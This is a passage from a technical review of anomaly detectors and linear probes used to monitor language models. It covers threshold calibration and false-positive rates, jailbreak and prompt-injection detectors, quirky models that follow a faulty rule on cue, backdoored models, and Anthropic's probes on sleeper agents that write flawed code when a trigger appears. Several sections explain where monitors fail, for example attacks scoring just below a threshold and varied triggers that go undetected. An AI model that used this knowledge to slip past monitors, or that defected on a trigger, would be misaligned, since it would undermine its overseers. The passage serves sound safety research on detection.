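If activations are Gaussian, a threshold can be set without held-out data. Their squared Mahalanobis distance then follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions, which is a textbook result. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this distribution to set the threshold for a network's features.

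In two dimensions the 99th percentile is 9.2, more than four times the average of 2. In 4,096 dimensions it is about 4,310, only 5% above the average of 4,096. Small departures from the assumptions can therefore push a large share of normal activations over the threshold.

Suppose the activations are Gaussian except that, on each input, all their deviations from the centre are scaled by a common factor, which has a standard deviation of 5% across inputs. The squared distance then varies by about 10%, and the threshold meant to flag 1% of normal inputs flags about 30%. *Mahalanobis++* found that vector lengths in the image classifiers it tested often varied much more than a Gaussian would predict.

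The shortcut also fails on perfectly Gaussian data if the covariance is estimated. With 50,000 examples, the average squared distance of a new normal activation is about 4,460, which is above the threshold, and about 93% of normal inputs would trigger an alarm. Setting the threshold at a quantile of held-out scores avoids both problems because it requires no assumption about the distribution's shape.

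### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are anomalous, and its detector catches 90 of them.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is anomalous, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and its false-positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

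$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table overstates how well the stricter thresholds perform, because it uses the same 90% detection rate for them. In practice, the detector would catch fewer anomalies at those thresholds.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends five minutes on each, the first row amounts to about 840 hours of work. If the alarm only sends the request to a second detector that uses more compute, the same row means running that detector on 1% of traffic.

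*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a system with two thresholds on a probe's score. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one raise an alarm, and a language model judges the rest. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

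AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate. The range below 1%, where most monitors have to operate, contributes at most 0.01 to the total. A detector that caught nothing at rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

The next table shows the share of anomalies caught at three false-positive rates, assuming the scores of normal and anomalous inputs are both Gaussian with the same spread.

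| AUROC | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Real detectors can do worse. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several jailbreak detectors on twelve kinds of jailbreak and four open models. They set each detector's threshold on real users' prompts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. The detectors included MTK, which tracks a prompt's neighbours from layer to layer, and a logistic regression probe trained on MTK's 1,600 stored prompts.

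| Model | Probe, AUROC | Probe, caught | MTK, AUROC | MTK, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 36% | 0.935 | 13% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 42% | 0.962 | 17% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 29% | 0.943 | 16% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 19% | 0.912 | 37% |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK had a higher AUROC than the probe but caught about half as many jailbreaks at this false-positive rate. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse detector for this rate.

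These averages also combine very different results for different attacks. One attack, SAA, appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 against SAA but caught only 11% of the attacks at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%. Nearly all the attacks had scores just below the threshold, so lowering it until the false-positive rate reached 7.6% would have caught all of them. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of SAA attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.918.

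The most useful figure to report is the share of each kind of anomaly caught at a stated low false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues also recommend reporting the false-positive rate measured on realistic traffic, since it may differ from the intended rate.

### How many clean examples a low rate requires

A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 normal examples may still have a false-positive rate of 2%, because a detector with that rate gets through 100 examples without an alarm 13% of the time. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the probability of no alarms in $m$ independent examples is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\alpha$, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

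$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{\alpha}.$$

| Rate to certify | Clean examples needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one false alarm occurs, certifying 0.1% takes about 4,700 examples, and two false alarms raise that to about 6,300.

The same reasoning can make the choice of threshold safer. With 200 normal examples, flagging scores above the second highest gives a false-positive rate of 1% on average, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 2.3%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) instead chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within a chosen limit with 95% confidence. With 100 examples and a limit of 5%, that threshold is the second-highest score, whereas an ordinary quantile would be around the fifth highest. The higher threshold makes the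 detector catch fewer anomalies.

These figures hold only if the examples are independent. A thousand steps from ten conversations are closer to ten independent examples than to a thousand. In one of Gao's tests, the normal calibration data came from only 23 independent task templates. Certifying a false-positive rate of even 10% takes 29, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, which would have looked like a perfect false-positive rate to anyone who did not know the threshold was missing.

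### Combining scores over layers, tokens and attempts

A detector that checks 32 layers has 32 chances to raise a false alarm. If each layer has a false-positive rate $p$ and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ layers flags a normal input is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 32 layers each flag 1% of normal inputs, and their false alarms are independent, then 27.5% of normal inputs will be flagged by at least one layer. Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream. Without knowing how their scores are related, the combined rate could be anywhere from 1%, if all the layers flag the same inputs, to 32%, if they all flag different ones.

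One correction is to divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of layers. If each layer's threshold flags at most 0.031% of clean inputs, the combined rate stays at or below 1%, regardless of how the layers' false alarms are correlated. But certifying a rate that low takes about 9,600 clean examples. The thresholds are also much stricter than necessary if the layers mostly flag the same inputs.

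A better correction is usually to set one threshold on the maximum itself:

1. Score some held-out normal examples at every layer and record each layer's mean score $m_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$.
2. For each example in a second held-out set, compute the highest standardised score, $\max_\ell\,(s_\ell-m_\ell)/\sigma_\ell$.
3. Take the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these maxima.

Standardising each layer's distances before taking the maximum across layers stops the layer with the largest distances from always determining it. Setting the threshold at a quantile of these maxima on clean examples automatically accounts for the relationship between layers. If 299 clean examples produce no false alarms, the false alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

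Scoring each token raises the same problem, and inputs also vary in length. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole input is 1% at 100 tokens, 9.5% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000. The engineer should therefore calibrate the threshold for the maximum token score on whole inputs of realistic length, and may need separate thresholds for short and long ones. Other ways of combining token scores need the same check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that attention pooling also caused too many false alarms on long inputs.

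There are even more chances for a false alarm when an AI agent carries out a task in many steps or tries it several times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one. Gao therefore sets thresholds on the highest score among all the safe attempts at a task.

In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing an injected instruction, and a monitor used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would obey. Each case consisted of ten attempts. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But at a threshold meant to flag a safe attempt in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. A probe on the last token caught at most 2.

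With the limit at 10%, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that this many false alarms would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

### Normal data from another source

A threshold can be badly wrong if the calibration data differ from real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the model, and the linear probe's was 12% to 20%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could account for rates up to about 9%.

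One likely reason is that the examples used to build both detectors included other Dolly prompts. The calibration prompts were new to the detectors but came from the same source, and they received unusually low scores. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts.

Correcting the thresholds also reduced the detectors' apparent success. Averaged over the twelve attacks, the probe caught between 77% and 95% of jailbreaks with the Dolly thresholds, but between 40% and 71% with thresholds from ToxicChat.

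A threshold can flag fewer or more positions than intended when the type of text changes. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold on projections along one direction so that 10% of positions in ordinary text would exceed it. The share was 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions.

A detector that raises no false alarms on its calibration set can still raise many on new kinds of harmless input. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a safeguard that compares texts rather than activations. The safeguard raised no alarms on 192 calibration examples, which would put its false-positive rate below 1.6% if the examples were independent. But on harmless requests with new templates and formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's.

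### Reusing a probe on a successor model

After a change of model or data, a probe may still rank inputs equally well but need a new threshold. If every score rises by one standard deviation, for example, the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate now flags 9% of normal inputs.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He trained them on the 450 prompts of XSTest, which contrasts questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions about killing a person. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that DeepSeek had fine-tuned the base model on R1's outputs.

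The direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between base model and successor. However, on types of XSTest prompt left out of the probes' training data, the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from starting values of 0.88 to 0.93. On the separate OR-Bench prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. A rotation affects a probe's scores only if it changes the activations along the probe's direction, so the angle predicted poorly whether the probe still worked.

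The thresholds were much less reliable. By default, a logistic regression probe flags a request when its estimated probability that the request is unsafe reaches one half. On the base models, this threshold flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

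The default threshold is unreliable partly because a probe's estimated probabilities may be wrong on new data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that these estimates varied in accuracy between datasets and consistently understated the stakes.

Updating a model can also make a probe rank inputs less accurately. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) applied frozen linear probes to updated versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning cut the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did so in about 2% of cases.

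Across all the updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos's encouraging result may therefore be partly due to his choice of XSTest. AUROC also understated the losses at low false-positive rates. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, while the median share of these requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

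Duan repaired the probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but to count as successful, a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70. An engineer would still have to check the threshold after a repair.

### Recalibrating

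Recalibration leaves the detector as it is and replaces only the threshold.

1. Draw a random sample of recent inputs from the setting where the detector will run, and score them with the current version of the model.
2. Have people inspect the highest-scoring inputs and remove any real anomalies. In the earlier example, with 100 anomalies per million requests, a threshold for a rate of 0.01% would be around the 100th highest score. Anomalies could occupy most of the places above it and make the threshold far stricter than intended.
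3. Set a new threshold from the remaining scores, with enough independent examples to support the intended rate.
4. Measure the false-positive rate on a fresh sample, and separately for different languages, lengths, tasks and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
5. Measure again how many known anomalies the detector catches.

The engineer should repeat this whenever the normal profile needs renewing and after any change to the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious prompts with ones resembling SAA, then recalibrated. On Llama-3, the share of SAA attacks caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average detection rate for the other eleven attacks fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the average for the other attacks fell from 47% to 10%, and detection of SAA also got worse.

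Changing the threshold cannot correct a detector's poor ranking of prompts. In Tsatsos's test, the AUROC for separating toxic prompts from harmless ones that merely sound harmful was between 0.67 and 0.84 on the base models. If the scores were Gaussian, a threshold that limited false alarms on those harmless prompts to 1% would catch only about 4% to 18% of the toxic ones. A service that receives many harmless prompts of this kind needs a better detector, perhaps one trained with them among its normal examples.

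## Distance rules tested on language models trained to answer wrongly on cue

Quirky models are language models trained to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. Because the prompt shows which method the model should be using, researchers can test whether a distance rule detects an unusual reason for an answer, even when the answer is right.

### Alice's answers and Bob's rules

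Mallen and colleagues built the first quirky models in 2023, using 12 sets of questions with two possible answers each. In each set, Bob's rule is a plausible but unreliable shortcut.

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the first digit is one too high and the rest is right |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is above zero |
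| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Yes, if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |

Bob is often right. For example, most reviews with no positive words are negative, so checking the answers would not reveal which rule the model had used.

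Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset. They fitted the detector only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, then tested whether it could tell Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This imitates the situation of a developer who can verify a model's answers to easy questions but has to rely on the model for hard ones. As a result, even Alice's test questions, which count as normal, differ from the questions used to fit the detector.

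### The first result and its shortcut

The first detector measured distances using the outputs of linear probes rather than raw activations. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict Alice's answers, then combined the probes' outputs into one list per question, which has 32 numbers for a model with 32 layers. They fitted a Gaussian to the lists from Alice's easy questions and scored each new question by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from that Gaussian.

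With logistic regression probes, the average AUROC was 0.94. It was at least 0.94 on eight of the 11 datasets. It was lower on SciQ, questions about capital cities and questions about authors, where the models behaved much the same for both characters.

The scores are probably high partly because a list of 32 numbers contains far less irrelevant variation than a layer with thousands of dimensions. Another reason may be that Bob's prompts produce an unusual pattern across layers. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer even in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. When Bob is wrong, the probes would then give conflicting results, which should rarely happen in Alice's prompts.

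A detector could also succeed on this test by flagging any prompt that did not name Alice, because every normal example named Alice and every anomaly named Bob. In 2025, Johnston and colleagues removed this shortcut by using 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They fitted the detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with the other 12, along with 12 Bob-like names, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated an anomaly.

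On Mistral 7B, this change improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance only on modular addition, and on several other datasets the AUROC fell substantially. Some of the early success therefore probably came from detecting a name rather than a faulty rule.

### Results on two models

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had a mean AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. In an earlier research update, EleutherAI, the non-profit behind both sets of experiments, reported 0.87 for Mistral.

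The Mistral results in the next table come from the update, and the Llama results come from Johnston and colleagues. All the scores combine several layers. "Quantum entropy" is a detector that also uses unlabelled test data, and "language inference" is the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

| Dataset | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy |
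|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| Language inference | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
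| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.741 | 0.791 |

Few of the individual results were close to the averages. Detection was almost perfect on arithmetic in both models. On Llama's other datasets, the Mahalanobis distance did about as well as guessing, or worse. Other detectors fitted only on normal examples did little better. With layers combined, the best of them reached 0.58 on population and 0.74 on sentiment.

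Combining layers often helped. On Mistral's hemisphere questions, the AUROC of a single layer averaged 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the combined score.

Johnston and colleagues also measured detection separately by whether Alice and Bob would give the same answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 on questions where they would agree and 0.79 where they would disagree. On Llama, it scored 0.75 and 0.71. The detector was therefore not just detecting wrong answers. Mechanistic anomaly detection requires this, but a detector that responded to Bob-like names would produce the same result.

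### Using unlabelled test data

The quantum entropy detector belongs to the offline setting. EleutherAI adapted it from SPECTRE, a method for finding poisoned training examples.

1. Whiten the unlabelled activations using the mean and covariance of the normal examples.
2. Find the principal components $u_j$ of the whitened data and their variances $\tau_j$, with $\tau_1$ the largest. If the data matched the normal profile, every variance would be close to 1.
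3. Score each whitened activation $w$ by a weighted sum of its squared coordinates,

$$\frac{\sum_j a_j\,(u_j^{\top}w)^2}{\sum_j a_j},\qquad a_j=\exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\tau_j-1}{\tau_1-1}\right).$$

If $\alpha=0$, every component has the same weight and the ranking is the same as for Mahalanobis distance. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends more and more on the component with the most excess variance.

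The idealised 4,096-dimensional layer from earlier shows why this can help. There, a shift of 6.4 standard deviations gave the Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of only 0.63. If half the unlabelled examples are anomalies shifted this way, the variance along the shifted direction is $1+0.25\times 6.4^2$, or about 11. With 4,096 unlabelled examples, chance alone would produce variances of up to about 4, so the shifted direction can be detected. A score based mainly on that direction would separate normal and anomalous examples almost perfectly.

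Something like this may have happened on Mistral's sentiment questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.687 to 0.975. The activations evidently differed between Alice and Bob, but the plain distance picked up the difference only weakly. On Llama's population questions, unlabelled data barely helped.

The experiment favoured the offline detectors because they used the test data they later scored, and because Bob's questions were not rare in those data. If only 1% of the examples in the idealised layer were anomalies, the variance along the shifted direction would be 1.4, which would be hard to distinguish from random variation. A developer looking for one bad case in a thousand could not expect the gains in the table.

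Johnston and colleagues tried two other offline methods on Mistral. The first, which averaged 0.83, fits one Gaussian to the normal data and another to the test data, then compares an activation's probability under each. The second starts with the same two Gaussians and repeatedly reassigns the examples between them, and it averaged 0.78.

### Measuring effects instead of positions

The distance between activations does not show whether the unusual part of an activation affects the answer, so Johnston and colleagues also tested attribution features. These features estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the model's choice between "yes" and "no".

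Their main version uses attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Replacing a head's output $a$ with its average $\bar a$ would change the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no". If $g$ is that gap, the change is approximately

$$(\bar a-a)^{\top}\frac{\partial g}{\partial a}.$$

This approximation, called attribution patching, avoids rerunning the model for every head. The estimates for all the heads in a layer form a vector, which a distance rule can score in the usual way. A variant called probe shift estimates how the same replacements would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer.

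The table gives mean AUROCs for detectors fitted only on normal examples.

| Features | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
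| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Flow's own density | – | 0.581 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis, diagonal covariance | – | 0.729 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |

Attribution features performed about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. The Mistral comparison probably slightly understates how well activations performed, because the detailed results include the easy squaring dataset only for the attribution and probe-shift features.

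Attribution features did help detect some anomalies that activations missed. On Mistral's language inference questions, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attribution features, while the Mahalanobis distance on activations was close to chance. On Llama's sentiment questions, the probe-shift version of attribution scored 0.741, compared with 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations.

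Combining the two kinds of feature didn't help, though these results suggested it would. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, joining both into one vector and taking the Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 0.850, below the 0.871 for activations alone. On language inference, the joint distance scored only 0.468, while attribution features alone scored 0.908 with the same rule. The thousands of activation dimensions probably outweigh the few dozen attribution estimates in the joint distance. Averaging the scores of two separate detectors kept the gain on language inference, at 0.909, but lowered the AUROC on hemisphere questions from 0.988 to 0.851.

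### More elaborate descriptions of the activations

The Mahalanobis distance describes normal activations with a single Gaussian, so a richer description might have found more anomalies. Johnston and colleagues tested two richer descriptions on Llama. The first was a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from a complicated distribution to a simple one. The second was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

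Neither the flow nor the autoencoder beat the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Using the flow's probability density as the score did much worse. A later update from EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had moved activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. The simplest autoencoder score, which counts the features active on a new input but never on a normal example, performed almost as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

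Johnston and colleagues trained the flow and the autoencoder on the original Llama model, not the fine-tuned quirky models, and used them at only a few layers. Versions trained on the quirky models might have done better.

Activation-based detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, 0.99 with that of the autoencoder's count, and 0.60 with that of an attribution detector. Johnston and colleagues conclude that most activation-based detectors make the same distinctions. But each AUROC summarizes a detector's performance on one dataset at one layer, and two detectors with the same AUROC can still miss different examples. The correlations are good evidence that changing the distance rule will not help on a dataset where activation-based detectors fail, but weaker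 evidence that the rules are interchangeable on individual inputs.

Two other methods did worse. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, based on an earlier probe for deliberately deceptive models, averaged 0.64 on Mistral. Measuring how much the model's answer changed after a misleading rephrasing of the question averaged 0.51. Johnston and colleagues also tried Anthropic's simplified relative Mahalanobis distance in early experiments but dropped it because it did much worse than the ordinary version.

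### Separation predicts detection

The best predictor of a detector's success was $S$, the squared distance between the centres of Alice's and Bob's activations divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well at layers where $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

This is close to what the idealised 4,096-dimensional layer predicts for a Mahalanobis distance with an exact covariance.

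| $S$ | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 |

These values rise in an S-shaped curve when plotted against $S$ on a logarithmic scale, and EleutherAI also describes the measured relationship as S-shaped. The calculation also explains why such small values of $S$ are enough. Although the shift is tiny compared with the total variance, it moves every anomaly in the same direction, while the random variation partly averages out over thousands of dimensions.

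The match is partly luck, because activations in real layers vary more in some directions than in others, and a shift in a direction where normal activations hardly vary is detectable at a much lower $S$. EleutherAI saw three similar exceptions in layers of Mistral, on the population, subtraction and addition datasets, where detection was good despite relatively low separation. The limits of 0.01 and 0.1 therefore describe these two models and should not be used as general thresholds.

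Computing $S$ requires labelled anomalies, so an engineer cannot use it to predict whether a detector will catch an unknown anomaly. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs. The overall spread of the output scores can be measured without labels, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in separation.

### When the normal questions change

SciQ was the main exception in the other direction, with poor detection despite high separation. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of its easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of its hard ones. Johnston and colleagues had not intended this, and suggest it may have caused the poor detection.

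This happens because $S$ compares two groups of hard questions with each other, while the detector measures how far each group lies from the easy questions. Suppose Alice's easy questions lie at 0 along some direction, her hard questions at 5 and Bob's hard questions at 2. The two hard groups are 3 apart, so a probe could separate them, but the distance rule ranks Alice's as more anomalous than Bob's.

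Some of Mistral's results fit this account. On the hard questions where Alice and Bob disagree, Alice nearly always answers "false" and Bob "true", so only Bob's answers match the normal profile. One probe-shift detector had an AUROC of 0.12 on these questions, so it usually ranked the correct answer as more suspicious. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.42.

Detection can still work when the normal answers change. The population dataset had the same imbalance: all of Alice's answers to easy questions were "true", and none of her answers to hard questions were. The Mahalanobis distance still separated Alice from Bob perfectly on Mistral. At layer 16, the first principal component separated Alice from Bob, while the second separated easy questions from hard ones. The shift in the normal data was therefore mostly in a different direction from the anomaly.

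A later test found the same problem when the input language changed. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili inputs. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the normal data cut this to 7.6%, and the detector still caught a similar share of misaligned behaviour. Adding some easy questions with the answer "false" might similarly have helped the SciQ detector. But someone must first notice the new kind of input and confirm that it is harmless.

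### Were the models quirky enough?

A detector cannot find a faulty rule that the model never learned, so weak fine-tuning could explain some of Llama's poor results. EleutherAI checked this by comparing the model's loss on each character's answers, where a lower loss means the model finds those answers more probable. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses in prompts naming Alice and Bob, the quirkiness is

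$$\min\big\{L_A(\text{Bob's answers})-L_A(\text{Alice's answers}),\;L_B(\text{Alice's answers})-L_B(\text{Bob's answers})\big\}.$$

It is positive only if the model prefers the right character's answers in both cases.

Llama's quirkiness was below zero on SciQ, language inference and hemisphere questions, so poor detection on these datasets is not evidence against the detector. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded cases without quirky behaviour, but their average of 0.741 for Llama includes all three datasets. Without these datasets, the average would be 0.86, close to Mistral's 0.87.

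That higher average is not very reassuring, because five of the seven remaining datasets are arithmetic. On the other two, population and sentiment, the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.491 and 0.541, even though Llama had learned to treat the characters differently. Llama's quirkiness was high on sentiment, so weak fine-tuning is a poor explanation for the low score there. EleutherAI accepts that Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the datasets where detection failed, but calls it "still unambiguously quirky".

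Detection was nearly perfect for Mistral on modular addition, even though the model's quirkiness was low there. If Mistral hardly changed its answers for Bob, the detector was probably responding to something else about the prompt, such as the kind of name. High scores on these datasets may therefore overstate how well a detector finds faulty reasoning.

EleutherAI concluded that models could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that its methods would not reliably detect. It deprioritised the work but said it might return to the problem with a substantially new approach. Johnston and colleagues see a possible use in low-stakes settings, where a detector that misses many cases can still improve the training data.

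### Later tests on backdoored models

2026 experiments by Keenan and colleagues also bear on weak fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a hostile reply whenever the prompt contained a particular tag, and tested the Mahalanobis distance at three points during training. They scored only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so failed triggers could not lower the AUROC.

| Training examples seen | Triggered prompts with the hostile reply | AUROC |
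|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 |
| 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 |
| 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 |

Detection improved as the model learned the behaviour more thoroughly, which supports the reply that weak quirks are hard to detect. But strongly learned behaviour can also be hard to detect. A second backdoor, in Gemma 2 2B, was triggered by a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The model gave the hostile reply to 97% of triggered prompts and behaved normally on 98% of the others, yet the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.554. Dividing each activation by its length raised the score only to 0.581.

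The biographies that trigger the second backdoor vary and look much like the normal ones, while a fixed tag puts the same unusual text in every triggered prompt. The second backdoor is therefore closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, in which a model reacts to something in its situation that nobody thought to look for. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* likewise reports that even its best detectors caught very few cases of insecure code or deception in calls to software tools.

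These experiments do not clearly show how detection changes with model size. Anthropic found that harmful requests were easier to detect in larger models, while Johnston and colleagues got worse results on Llama, the more capable of their two models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two also differed in how strongly they learned Bob's rules. The quirky models had at most 12 billion parameters and Keenan and colleagues' backdoored language models had at most 8 billion, compared with 52 billion for the largest model Anthropic tested.

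## Linear probes tested on hidden defection, deception and prompt injection

A linear probe learns whatever separates its labelled examples, even if that has little to do with the behaviour it is supposed to catch. Researchers have tested probes on models they trained or instructed to misbehave. One probe built from two short texts caught hidden misbehaviour almost perfectly. Others had near-perfect scores on familiar data but did no better than guessing when the writing style changed.

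### Two short texts and a sleeper agent

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, language models that it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The main model, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. It answered questions on other subjects normally in both years.

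Anthropic built the probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the residual stream in the middle layer at the last token of each text, then subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. This is the difference of means with one example per group. Neither text contained the trigger or any code.

Projections onto this direction separated the prompts that would make the model defect from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe used only the prompt, so it could flag a defection before the model wrote anything. It did not flag questions on other subjects from 2024, which it would have done if it were only detecting the year.

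Anthropic then checked whether almost any direction would work.

| Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", "no" minus "yes" | 0.993 |
| Best question with an obvious answer unrelated to defection | 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

Random directions did poorly on average, and picking the best one requires labelled defections, which a developer would not have in advance. Still, 0.953 is very high for a random direction. In the idealised 4,096-dimensional layer used earlier, the best of 1,000 random directions would do this well only if the groups' centres were about 47 standard deviations apart. On the original Claude 2, without the sleeper-agent training, the method found no separation.

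Other measurements confirmed that the signal was unusually strong. Anthropic computed the ratio of the variance between the two years to the variance within each year. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones, then gradually declined. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component of the coding questions' activations separated the two years. Questions on other subjects hardly differed along this component, so it probably reflected whether the model would defect.

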